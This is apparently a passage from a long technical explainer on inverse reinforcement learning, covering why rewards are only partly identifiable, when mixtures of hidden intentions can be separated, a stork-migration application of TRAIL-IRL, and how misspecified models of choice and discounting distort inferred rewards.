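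Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards disagree about policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that, whatever the true reward, some pair of rewards that fit the behaviour will be at distance 1 after any change in the discount factor, however small, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. The same holds after any change in the transition probabilities, even of a single state, so fitting the original behaviour guarantees nothing in the new environment. These are worst-case results, meaning that some reward that fits will go badly wrong, but a particular program may not return that reward. The result for transitions also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, although the broken "move" shows that a change in transitions can cause problems without this assumption.

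The ambiguity also matters if we take the inferred reward to describe what the agent wants. The two-state rewards rank all policies the same way, but they have different implications for whether the agent values being in state 2.

### What EM does along the flat directions

The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so shaping the reward leaves it exactly unchanged. In EM, the E-step computes responsibilities from the policies alone, and each intention's reward can be shaped separately without changing the M-step's objective. If rewards may depend freely on location and action, as in PRISM, three intentions in the 127-node maze leave 381 numbers undetermined, even if EM has separated the three policies correctly, which is a separate problem. EM's guarantee still holds, and the responsibilities and policies can converge as usual, but the choice among equivalent rewards has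 to depend on something other than the data.

The starting point may determine which of the equivalent rewards a search returns. Suppose an M-step adjusts the four rewards of the two-state example directly by gradient ascent. The gradient has no component along a flat direction, so the final reward keeps the first guess's component in that direction. With unlimited data, a search that starts from zero ends at −0.25 for staying in state 1, −0.22 for moving to state 2, 0.75 for staying there and −0.28 for leaving. A search that starts from the shaped reward stays at 0, 9, 0 and −10, which has the same likelihood. A program that starts each fit from random weights, as the published pseudocode of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues does, will return a partly random reward whenever its features leave a direction flat.

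Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can also narrow down the rewards that explain the same behaviour. If no weighted combination of the features equals a shaping term, other than a constant, then adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves the likelihood the same. The fit is then unique up to that constant, because whoever chose the features ruled out the alternatives.

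A third possibility is a regulariser, a penalty that the program subtracts from the likelihood to favour some rewards over others. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a natural way to make the reward identifiable, smooth or sparse. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity as one of its assumptions for picking a reward. In the two-state example, the original reward is the only one on the list with a single nonzero entry, so a strong enough preference for sparsity would recover it. If the agent's real reward were the shaped one, the same method would still return the original, which fits the behaviour equally well.

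The form of the model can implicitly select one of the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods based on maximum-entropy IRL tacitly treat the agent as myopic, choosing by immediate reward alone. This amounts to making $v$ constant, so the inferred reward is the log-probability of each action, up to a constant. An action the agent took for the sake of a later reward then appears to be rewarding in itself.

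### Assumptions that buy a unique reward

Economists usually fix the reward by assuming they already know it for one action, called the anchor, in every state. In Rust's bus model the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang explains how the rewards for the other actions follow. Suppose that in the two-state example staying has zero reward in both states. The soft Bellman equation for staying becomes $V(s)=0.9\,V(s)-\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)$, which gives values of 10.94 and 1.70. Putting these into the formula for the reward gives 9 for moving to state 2 and −10 for leaving it, which is the shaped reward. If we instead assume that moving has zero reward, the same steps give the original reward.

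Both assumptions sound reasonable, and there are others. One convention requires the rewards in each state to average zero. Another, from Belomestny and colleagues, picks the reward with the smallest average squared value, weighting each choice by how often the agent makes it.

| Convention | Stay in 1 | Move to 2 | Stay in 2 | Leave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pays nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
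| Staying pays nothing | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Rewards in each state average zero | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.725 | −0.725 |
| Smallest average square | −0.68 | −0.63 | 0.32 | −0.74 |

All four rewards produce the same policy, so no amount of behaviour could show that a convention is wrong. Belomestny and colleagues say that their criterion selects one representative of the rewards that fit and does not by itself remove the ambiguity. We can learn something about the agent from a convention only if it comes from outside the behaviour, such as from a bus company's knowledge of what an engine costs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a medical example, in which separate records of patients' outcomes could supply the average reward in each state.

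A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike an anchor, this limits how the agent can behave, so behaviour can refute it. If only the state mattered, the two-state agent would compare its options only by where they lead, so it would choose state 2 equally often from either state. But it does so 67% of the time from state 1 and 84% from state 2, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a system that usually has more equations than unknowns, so most policies fail it. The assumption also rules out in advance that an agent values an action itself rather than its result.

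Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. For example, a piece on a chessboard that must step to a neighbouring square every turn alternates between black and white. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every white one doesn't change its choices, because each gain is cancelled by the discounted loss on the next step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without randomness, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The chessboard fails this condition because black squares link only to black squares and white only to white. More generally, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that one condition determines both whether a state-only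 reward is unique and whether watching two agents with the same reward but different discount factors would identify it.

Adversarial IRL, a method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a classifier to tell the observed agent's steps from those of a policy that is learning to imitate it. The classifier's score has the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ the value function. Kang shows that, without randomness in the environment, perfect training makes this score equal to $\log\pi(a|s)$, so the score contains no more information than the policy. $g$ is guaranteed to be the true reward up to a constant only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment has no randomness, the links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. With random transitions, for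 example, recovering the reward needs a further condition on the transition probabilities, which the method cannot enforce.

A known deadline can replace the state-only assumption. Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, its reward stays the same throughout, and we know the value it places on the final state. The agent's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state, so we can infer the differences in reward between actions from it. The second-to-last choice also depends on the values of the states the agent could reach next, which fixes the level of reward in one state relative to another. Cao and colleagues prove that for many environments a long enough horizon determines such a reward up to a constant. In the two-state example, two steps starting from state 1 are enough.

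## When can a mixture of hidden rewards be separated?

The last section took the agent's policy as known. If several kinds of agent produced a log and nobody labelled the trajectories, even unlimited data would give us only the probability of each trajectory in the whole population. We have to infer each kind's policy and its share of the population from those probabilities, but different combinations of policies and shares can produce the same probabilities. We therefore may not be able to tell how each kind of agent behaves, and even if we could, potential shaping and the unknown scale of the reward would still leave its reward ambiguous.

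### One, two and three decisions

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A and B. Half the agents choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If we see only one decision from each agent, A comes up half the time, as it would if every agent were indifferent, so watching more agents doesn't help us tell the two cases apart.

Two decisions from each agent begin to reveal how consistent the agents are. The probability that an agent chooses A both times (AA) is $0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2=0.41$, whereas indifferent agents would do so a quarter of the time, so there must be at least two types. But a population in which 40% of agents choose A with probability 0.990 and 60% with probability 0.173 also produces AA with probability 0.41 and chooses A half the time overall. For any share of agents that prefer A between 39% and 61%, some pair of policies fits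 these probabilities.

At temperature 1, each agent in the original population gets 2.2 more reward from its preferred action than from the other. In the alternative population, the agents that prefer A get 4.6 more reward from A than from B, while the rest get only 1.6 more from B than from A. EM could return either answer, depending on its starting values.

Three decisions per agent separate the two populations. In the original, the probability of AAA is 0.365 and the probability of exactly two As is 0.135. In the alternative, they are 0.391 and 0.057. We have three independent frequencies (for one, two and three As) and three unknowns (two choice probabilities and a share). In general, $T$ repeats of one decision give $T$ independent frequencies, while $K$ types have $2K-1$ unknowns, so we need at least $2K-1$ repeats. We need fewer if we know the shares. For example, two decisions would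 be enough if we knew that the two types were equally common, as the observer of the four toy trajectories assumed.

This works only if we know how many types there are. Suppose that 40% of agents choose A with probability 0.947, 40% choose it with probability 0.053, and the remaining 20% choose it with probability 0.5. These three types give every sequence of three decisions the same probability as the original two. With a fourth decision the probabilities differ, but only slightly. For example, AAAA has probability 0.3345 with three types and 0.3281 with two.

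The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so observing more decisions cannot determine which one is type 1. With $K$ types there are $K!$ equivalent numberings, which statisticians call label switching. This is harmless when we only want the most likely set of policies, but it matters when we average the results of several EM runs. If one run gives two types the values 0.9 and 0.1, and another run numbers them the other way round, both averages are 0.5.

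### How many observations are enough?

*Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives general answers for two kinds of model. One is the latent-class model, in which each individual belongs to a hidden type and its decisions are independent of each other once we know the type. The proofs rest on a theorem by Kruskal about three observed variables. For two types, his condition is that the types behave differently in each of three decisions. With more than three decisions, we can sort them into three bundles and treat each bundle as a single decision with more possible outcomes. It follows that $2\lceil\log_2K\rceil+1$ two-option decisions are enough for $K$ types, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three decisions are therefore enough for two types, five for four types, and seven for eight types.

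These results hold generically, meaning for all parameter values except a set with zero volume. A mixture drawn at random has zero probability of landing in that set, but a mixture with a special structure may lie inside it. Repeating one identical decision creates such a structure, because each type then has the same choice probability every time. This is why separating four types takes only five different decisions but seven repeats of the same one.

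A mixture can be impossible to separate even when the data supply more independent frequencies than the model has unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three types and four two-option decisions, which has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies. The distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many mixtures fit each one.

If two types have the same policy, the data determine only their combined share. Three of the five clusters in the puddle experiment were copies, so their individual shares were meaningless.

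In hidden Markov models, the observations before, at and after a given step are independent once we know the hidden state at that step, so they can serve as the three bundles. With $K$ hidden states and two possible values for each observation, $2K-1$ consecutive observations suffice. Fewer are needed when each observation can take more values. For example, five hidden states need nine observations if there are two possible values, but three if there are at least five.

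One exception is an agent that picks one of two intentions afresh at every step, with equal probability, and chooses action A with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Its actions are independent coin flips, so we can't recover the intentions from a trajectory of any length. We can separate intentions only because they persist from one step to the next. The theorem also assumes that each observation depends only on the hidden state, but in an MDP the action also depends on the visible state, which depends on earlier actions.

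### Hidden types in a changing environment

*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) allows for a visible state that changes over time. In its simplest case, the environment responds to actions in the same way for every type. Three periods are then enough to separate the types if the visible state can take at least as many values as there are types and the types' choices respond to it differently enough.

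The changing state helps because it increases the number of restrictions the data impose. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006), an earlier version of the work, starts from two types whose choice probabilities may differ from one period to the next. Over $T$ periods, the data impose $2^T-1$ restrictions on $2T+1$ unknowns. Two periods give three restrictions on five unknowns, and three periods give seven restrictions on seven unknowns. If the state can take $d$ values, the number of restrictions grows roughly as $d^T$. Watching agents in many different situations can therefore partly make up for short trajectories.

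Separating the types reduces the ambiguity in their rewards to what it would be without hidden types, as Kasahara and Shimotsu point out, but it doesn't make those rewards unique.

Separating the mixture is harder if each choice affects the next, as with the cola buyers' habits. Kasahara and Shimotsu give conditions under which six periods are enough. They select sequences with the same value in periods 1, 3 and 5. Given the type, the values in periods 2, 4 and 6 are then independent, so the result for three observations applies.

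In *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Higgins and Jochmans (2023) argue that this is not sufficient, because of label swapping. The analysis runs separately for each value that the sequences share, and the numbering of the types can differ between runs. Suppose that among households that last bought Coca-Cola, one type buys it again 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. Among those that last bought Pepsi, one type buys it again 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. These types can be paired in two ways, which imply quite different rewards. If the type that repeats Coca-Cola 90% of the time is the one that repeats Pepsi 80% of the time, it has a strong habit and the other type likes variety. If it is the one that repeats Pepsi 20% of the time, it prefers Coca-Cola and the other type prefers Pepsi.

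Sequences that move between the two brands can determine the pairing. Higgins and Jochmans use them to prove that four consecutive observations suffice under three conditions. First, after every observation, the types must differ enough in what they do next. Second, for every observation, there must be some way of returning to it whose probability is different for each type. Third, every type must be able to move between some observation and all the others. With four periods, the number of types cannot exceed the number of possible observations, though longer sequences raise this limit. Their paper lists Arcidiacono and Miller's among the works that cite the 2009 result to claim identification.

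The requirement that types respond differently enough is hard to check. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, quotes Kasahara and Shimotsu's remark that their version "is not empirically testable from the observed data". Higgins and Jochmans's first condition, by contrast, is directly testable. Bunting looks for assumptions about the reward that guarantee enough variation. His reward is a weighted sum of state variables, at least some of which vary continuously, and the agent chooses soft-optimally. Under some further conditions, the data then determine the distribution of the weights, even if every agent has different weights. Restricting the reward in this way helps to separate the types because it links their behaviour across states. But Bunting also fixes the reward of one action at zero, which is the economists' anchor again.

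### Annotators with hidden tastes

Annotators who compare a language model's answers may also have different tastes. If we use EM to fit a mixture to their comparisons, each annotator corresponds to a trajectory and each comparison to a decision.

Separating the rewards can fail completely if each annotator makes only one comparison, or if the dataset doesn't record who made which. Suppose annotators choose between two answers by the exponential rule, as in the last section's noisy comparisons, and half of them have reward $r$ while the other half have $-r$. For any pair of answers, one half prefers the first answer with probability $p$ and the other half with probability $1-p$, so the first answer is chosen half the time overall. Even unlimited comparisons of every pair would look as if they came from one annotator with no preferences.

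Several comparisons by the same annotator help for the same reason as several decisions by the same agent do. If every annotator judges the same three pairs independently, and the two types differ on each pair, Kruskal's theorem guarantees that we can recover the types' shares and their choice probabilities on those pairs. If annotators judge different pairs, the theorem doesn't apply directly, and we have to rely on the form of the reward to relate choices on one pair to choices on another.

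Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers also gives more information. Suppose one type of annotator gives the answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally common type gives them −2, 0 and 2. Annotators then pick the middle answer 12% of the time and each of the others 44% of the time. A single type with these frequencies would prefer the first answer to the middle one in 79% of pairwise comparisons. The two types together prefer it in 50%, so no single type can fit both kinds of data.

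### Different rewards or different randomness?

Types may differ in how randomly they act as well as in their rewards. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, give the example of two shoppers heading for the same electronics shop. One walks straight there, while the other keeps turning into side corridors. A method that assumes both act with the same randomness, or temperature, can attribute the difference only to their rewards, so it may infer two sets of preferences where there is one.

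The TRAIL-IRL method assumes that there are $K$ rewards and $H$ temperatures, and that each trajectory keeps one of the $K\times H$ combinations throughout. Zhu and colleagues call this a crossed mixture because every reward can occur with every temperature. With two rewards and two temperatures, there are four groups of trajectories but only two rewards to estimate.

The method uses two conventions to choose one reward from each family of equivalent ones. Like an earlier convention, centring requires the rewards in each state to average zero. Normalisation then divides the reward and the temperature by the same number, so that the reward has a root-mean-square size of 1. For example, the two-state agent from the last section had temperature 1 and a reward of 1 for staying in state 2. With all actions and states weighted equally, the method would represent it with a temperature of 1.86 and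 rewards of −0.42 for staying and 0.42 for moving in state 1, and 1.35 for staying and −1.35 for leaving in state 2.

Under these conventions, Zhu and colleagues prove that long enough trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the shares, and the numbers $K$ and $H$, up to relabelling. They assume that we know the environment's transition probabilities, its distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the features that make up the reward. They also assume that an agent can reach every state from every other and that every combination of reward and temperature occurs.

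The proof first imagines very long trajectories. The share of time an agent spends on each state and action then settles at values that depend on its policy. Trajectories from different combinations settle at different values, so they form separate groups. Each group's values reveal its policy, and its size reveals its share. The second part of the proof shows that a finite length is enough. We can compute the probability of any trajectory by multiplying matrices with $KH|S|$ rows, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A result from linear algebra then implies that two such mixtures agree on trajectories of every length if they agree on those of length

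$$T=2KH|S|-1.$$

For 80 states, two rewards and two temperatures, this is 639 steps. For one state and two groups, it is three, as in the example with A and B. This length is sufficient, but shorter trajectories may also work. For instance, a single agent needs no more than $|S|$ steps, and one step is enough if it can start in any state.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a mixture of $KH$ rewards with a common temperature cannot reproduce a crossed mixture with several temperatures, given trajectories of this length. But the result requires every reward in both models to have size 1. In one of their examples, agents choose among three actions, and they prefer their favourite to each of the others at odds of 98 to 1 if they are consistent and 4 to 3 if they are erratic. Without the size restriction, a mixture with a common temperature of 1 reproduces this behaviour exactly, with the favourite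 action's reward exceeding each of the others by 4.6 for the consistent agents and 0.29 for the erratic ones.

An ordinary mixture, such as that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, can represent the same behaviour as the crossed mixture, because each reward can have its own size. The crossed mixture needs fewer parameters and shows which groups have rewards that differ only in size. We still can't tell whether the wandering shopper is more erratic or just cares less about the electronics shop, because the size of a reward is still unknown.

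### Fitting the crossed mixture

TRAIL-IRL computes responsibilities and shares in the usual way, but for each combination of reward and temperature. The rest of the M-step updates the rewards, then the temperatures. For each reward, TRAIL-IRL counts the actions taken in each state, weighted by responsibility, and pools the evidence from all temperatures. It takes a gradient step, rescales the reward to size 1, and keeps the result only if the M-step's objective has not fallen. It then searches a grid of values for each temperature and applies the same test. These tests make TRAIL-IRL a generalised EM algorithm.

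EM may still stop at a local maximum, so the program runs it from many starting points. To get the first, it estimates one policy from all the trajectories together, converts that policy into a centred reward, and finds the nearest reward the features can express. The other starting points vary the direction of this reward and the spacing of the temperatures.

The simulations use an eight-by-ten grid on which agents can stay put or move in eight directions. When trajectories were ten steps long, observing more agents improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting of individual trajectories, because ten steps contain little evidence about any one agent. Longer trajectories improved both. The true rewards were already centred and normalised, so the tests show that the program finds the chosen representative of each family of rewards.

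The crossed model also predicted new trajectories better than a common-temperature model with the same number of groups. With two rewards and two temperatures, the typical gain in log-likelihood was about 0.002 per action, which makes a 1,000-step trajectory nearly nine times more probable. But the common-temperature model required every reward to have size 1, so this comparison doesn't show an advantage over an ordinary mixture.

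### Choosing the number of intentions

We can't determine the number of types from the likelihood alone, because adding a type never lowers the maximum likelihood. The extra type can copy an existing one or have a share close to zero. Bunting notes that, in general, the data identify only a lower bound on the number of types. Stronger assumptions, such as Bunting's or the testable condition of Higgins and Jochmans, can identify the number itself.

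A common solution is to penalise complexity. TRAIL-IRL uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC}=-2\,\ell+d\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the maximised log-likelihood, $d$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of trajectories. The program fits each candidate pair of $K$ and $H$ and picks the one with the lowest score. In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, it found the right numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90 to 100% of runs. The true model was always among the candidates there. If it isn't, the criterion may add types to make up for a missing feature or a wrong model of choice.

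Dirichlet-process methods let the number grow during fitting instead. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* visits the trajectories one at a time. Before looking at the actions in a trajectory, it gives these probabilities to an existing intention $k$ and to a new one:

$$P(\text{intention }k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new intention})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

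Here $M$ is the number of trajectories, $M_k$ is the number of other trajectories currently assigned to intention $k$, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how readily new intentions appear. With 48 trajectories and $\alpha=1$, each trajectory has a prior probability of 1/48 of being assigned to a new intention. The E-step then multiplies these prior probabilities by the likelihood of the trajectory's actions under each intention's policy. The program deletes any intention with no trajectories left.

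In simulated grids with between one and six true rewards, versions of the method that fixed the number of rewards at two or five imitated the agents less well when that number was wrong. The adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number, but its results depend on $\alpha$. In a test with three true rewards, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values gave fewer intentions and higher values gave more, and both made imitation worse. The researchers could identify the best values because they knew the true rewards, but with an unfamiliar agent, choosing $\alpha$ means assuming how many goals to expect.

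### Storks on migration

Zhu and colleagues applied TRAIL-IRL to GPS records of 79 white storks on their autumn migration. Each of the 140 trajectories covers one bird's movements in one year. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 cells, each 20 km across. Each day, a bird's action is to stay in its cell or move in one of eight directions. The reward has five features, which describe where the bird is likely to be the next day and whether it stays put.

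The model with four rewards and three temperatures had the best BIC score. Birds with the first reward flew directly south-west, covering about 46 km a day. Those with the second took a similar direction but stopped more often, those with the third mostly stayed in the north, and those with the fourth went furthest south. The evidence for exactly four rewards is weak, since a model with three rewards and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse. The best model with a common temperature scored 179 points worse, but its rewards again had to be equal in size. The scores were also calculated as if all 140 trajectories were independent, although some come from the same bird in different years.

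The study is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For this many states and groups, 189,431 steps per trajectory would be sufficient, but the average trajectory has about 74. Shorter trajectories may be enough, especially with only five features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The researchers also estimated the transition probabilities from the same records, whereas the theorem assumes they are known. Three of the twelve combinations of reward and temperature were practically empty, although the theorem requires all of them to occur.

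The birds' ages, which the program did not use in the fit, give better support for the groups. Birds in the direct south-western group averaged 0.17 years old, and those that stayed in the north averaged 2.4 years. Each additional year raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by about 11 percentage points. This agrees with a separate study of Portuguese storks, where the share migrating to Africa fell from 98% in their first year to 33% in their third. The agreement suggests that the program found real differences in behaviour. It doesn't show that older birds have a different reward, because they might want the same food as younger ones and be better at getting it nearby. Zhu and colleagues mention research in which adults outcompeted juveniles at rubbish tips.

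The temperatures are even harder to interpret. Birds with higher fitted temperatures flew less directly, as expected, but they also tended to be further ahead of their group. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier work on storks flying together, in which the birds in front circled irregularly as they searched for rising air, and those behind watched them and circled more smoothly. If the same is true here, some of the behaviour modelled as random is a purposeful search for lift, which none of the five features describes.

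## What if the agent does not choose the way the model assumes?

TRAIL-IRL, like every method so far, relies on a model of choice, usually soft optimality, to link reward to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer when we don't know the link. They call it the planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy, so an agent with reward $R$ has policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know $\pi$ in every situation, so watching the agent for longer can't help. We then have to infer both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$ alone.

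### One policy, many planners

If an agent in the two-state environment always moves to state 2 and stays there, at least four pairs of planner and reward fit its policy exactly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest long-run value | 1 for staying in state 2 |
| Takes the action with the lowest long-run value | −1 for staying in state 2 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
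| Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |

The rule-follower would behave the same with any other reward. So if we assume nothing about the planner, we can't rule out any reward by looking at the policy.

A soft-optimal agent also has an anti-rational double, with the opposite reward and a negative temperature. Changing both signs also changes the sign of every value, so the exponent $(Q-V)/\lambda$ stays the same and EM would find the same likelihood for both agents. Fixing the temperature at 1 excludes the double by assumption. In the shutdown log, the double would be a model whose reward favours shutdown but which usually picks the action it values least. This explanation fits the log equally well, and we reject it because of what we believe about agents in general.

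An agent that minimises $-R$ acts exactly like one that maximises $R$ in every environment we could put it in. Observing the agent in new environments therefore doesn't help us tell the two apart, though it often helps with potential shaping.

The choice between the pairs does matter if the planner changes. If developers make an agent better at maximising its reward, an agent that was pursuing $R$ will get more of $R$, but an anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ will start doing the opposite of what it did before. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

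### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward does little to rule out the rule-follower. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof starts from the simplest pair that fits the policy. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy. Adding another instruction, to follow this policy whatever the reward, gives a program for the rule-follower. Both instructions are short, so the rule-follower is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The same reasoning covers the agent that gets a reward for whatever it does. Anti-rational doubles are even easier to produce, because they take only two minus signs.

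The length of these instructions depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single character specifies the intended pair and every other pair needs enormously long instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations are short, and leave the cutoff for "short" to intuition.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair for a human is more complex than the rule-follower. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that captures our judgements about human rationality would have to specify the size of every such bias. Those judgements also differ between cultures, and sometimes within one person from one conversation to the next, so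 the policy alone can't determine them. If the intended pair needs 50 more bits than the rule-follower, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes it about $10^{15}$ times less probable.

This part of the argument is weaker for some artificial agents. If a program searches for actions that score well on a simple reward, its own planner and reward may be the shortest description of its behaviour. But the rule-follower and the anti-rational double would still be only a few instructions longer, so a preference for simplicity would barely distinguish between the three, instead of strongly favouring the wrong answer.

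Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalising running time doesn't exclude the rule-follower, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours a rule-follower with zero reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the agent that gets a reward for whatever it does. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. That excludes the degenerate pairs above, but we can combine them into new ones, such as an agent that follows a rule in half the states and collects immediate rewards in the other half. The requirement also can't exclude an anti-rational double, because its planner and reward are each about as complex as the original's.

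### What extra assumptions buy

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about rewards and rationality that we didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. How much would we have to assume about an AI agent?

An observer may not need a complete model of how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate consider agents that take every action sometimes and the best action most often, but whose other choices can follow any pattern. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that such an agent is Boltzmann-rational, so that its action probabilities depend exponentially on ordinary optimal values. The inferred reward will still have the same optimal policies as the true one. The observer has to know the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and can't rely on the inferred ranking of suboptimal actions. The result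 also depends heavily on the assumption that the best action is the most common one, which excludes anti-rational agents in advance.

Even a soft-optimal agent can violate the model's assumption about how it chooses. Suppose two corridors each lead to a room with ten doors. In the first room, one door gives a reward of 1 and the rest are terrible. In the second, every door gives 0.5. The first corridor is better, and if we ignore discounting, a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 takes it 62% of the time. The soft-optimal agent differs only in which values go into the exponential. Because it also values randomness, it values the second room at $0.5+\log 10\approx2.8$ and the first at about 1, so it takes the second corridor 86% of the time. An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational agent will infer that the second corridor leads to more reward.

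Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. If we learn the planner from tasks where we know the reward, we have to assume that the agent plans the same way in tasks where we don't. For an AI system, that assumption may be false in the tasks that matter most, for instance if the known tasks are all routine.

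Researchers can also build known biases into the model of choice. Skalse and Abate report a 2021 finding by Chan and colleagues that wrong models of human choice could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduced the errors. The improvement is encouraging because, in theory, a model can be almost right and still give no useful guarantee.

### Which mistakes an inferred reward survives

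*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies an observer whose model of the agent is wrong. It measures the error in the inferred reward on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, where two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart and 1 means the inferred reward ranks all policies in the opposite order than the true reward does. The table gives the results for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents.

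| What the observer gets wrong | Largest error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Temperature, by any amount | 0 |
| Discount factor, however slightly | At least 0.5 |
| Transition probabilities, however slightly | At least 0.5 |
| The agent's action probabilities, however slightly | No guarantee below 1 |

The result for temperature holds only if the temperature is the same in every state. If an agent takes more care over some decisions than others, the observer may misjudge how much each decision matters to the agent. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the inferred reward would at least have the right optimal policies.

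Putting numbers into one of their examples shows the problem with the discount factor. An agent can go straight to an exit for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour that gives no reward. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it prefers to go straight. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.89 could infer that the first step of the detour has a reward of −890 and the second a reward of 1,000. Discounted at 0.89, these rewards cancel, so they fit the agent's behaviour. Discounted at the correct value of 0.9, they add up to 10, which makes the detour look much better than going straight.

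Few programs would return such a strange reward, since a mild preference for small numbers would exclude it. But long delays can cause errors even when the rewards are ordinary. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 1 now and 2.7 after 100 steps. An observer who sees this indifference but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer that the later reward is 169. If an agent's tasks take hundreds of steps, a modest error in the discount factor could lead the observer to greatly overestimate how much the agent values its final goal.

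Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about transitions with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. Suppose it loses 1 for each move straight to the right and gains 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right then earns an average reward of 1, so the agent does so. An observer who doesn't know about the slipping will conclude that it likes moving right, but on a grid without slipping it would go left. If the original grid slipped only 2% of the time, the reward for each diagonal move to the right would have to be 99 to keep the average at 1. So the theorem covers arbitrarily small errors, but smaller errors need more extreme rewards to produce this reversal.

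When an agent is almost indifferent, small errors in the action probabilities can reverse the preference we infer. An agent that chooses action A 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from one that chooses it 49.9% of the time, and even 10,000 observations wouldn't reliably distinguish them. Considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as we like without making the preference any stronger.

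These are again worst-case results, and some may no longer hold if we restrict the reward. For example, if we know that only one transition carries any reward, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Even then, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the exact ranking of policies only if the observer's mistake has the same effect as a change of temperature.

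### Preferences that change with time

The observer may be wrong about the form of discounting as well as its rate. A discount factor implies exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people and other animals better. It gives a reward after $t$ steps the weight $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a constant, so each further step of delay reduces the reward's value by a smaller proportion.

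Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising gives $-16$, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives $30$. Going home gives $0$ and ends the episode. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home looks better.

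What the agent does depends on how it deals with this conflict:

- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent does foresee it and goes home straight away.

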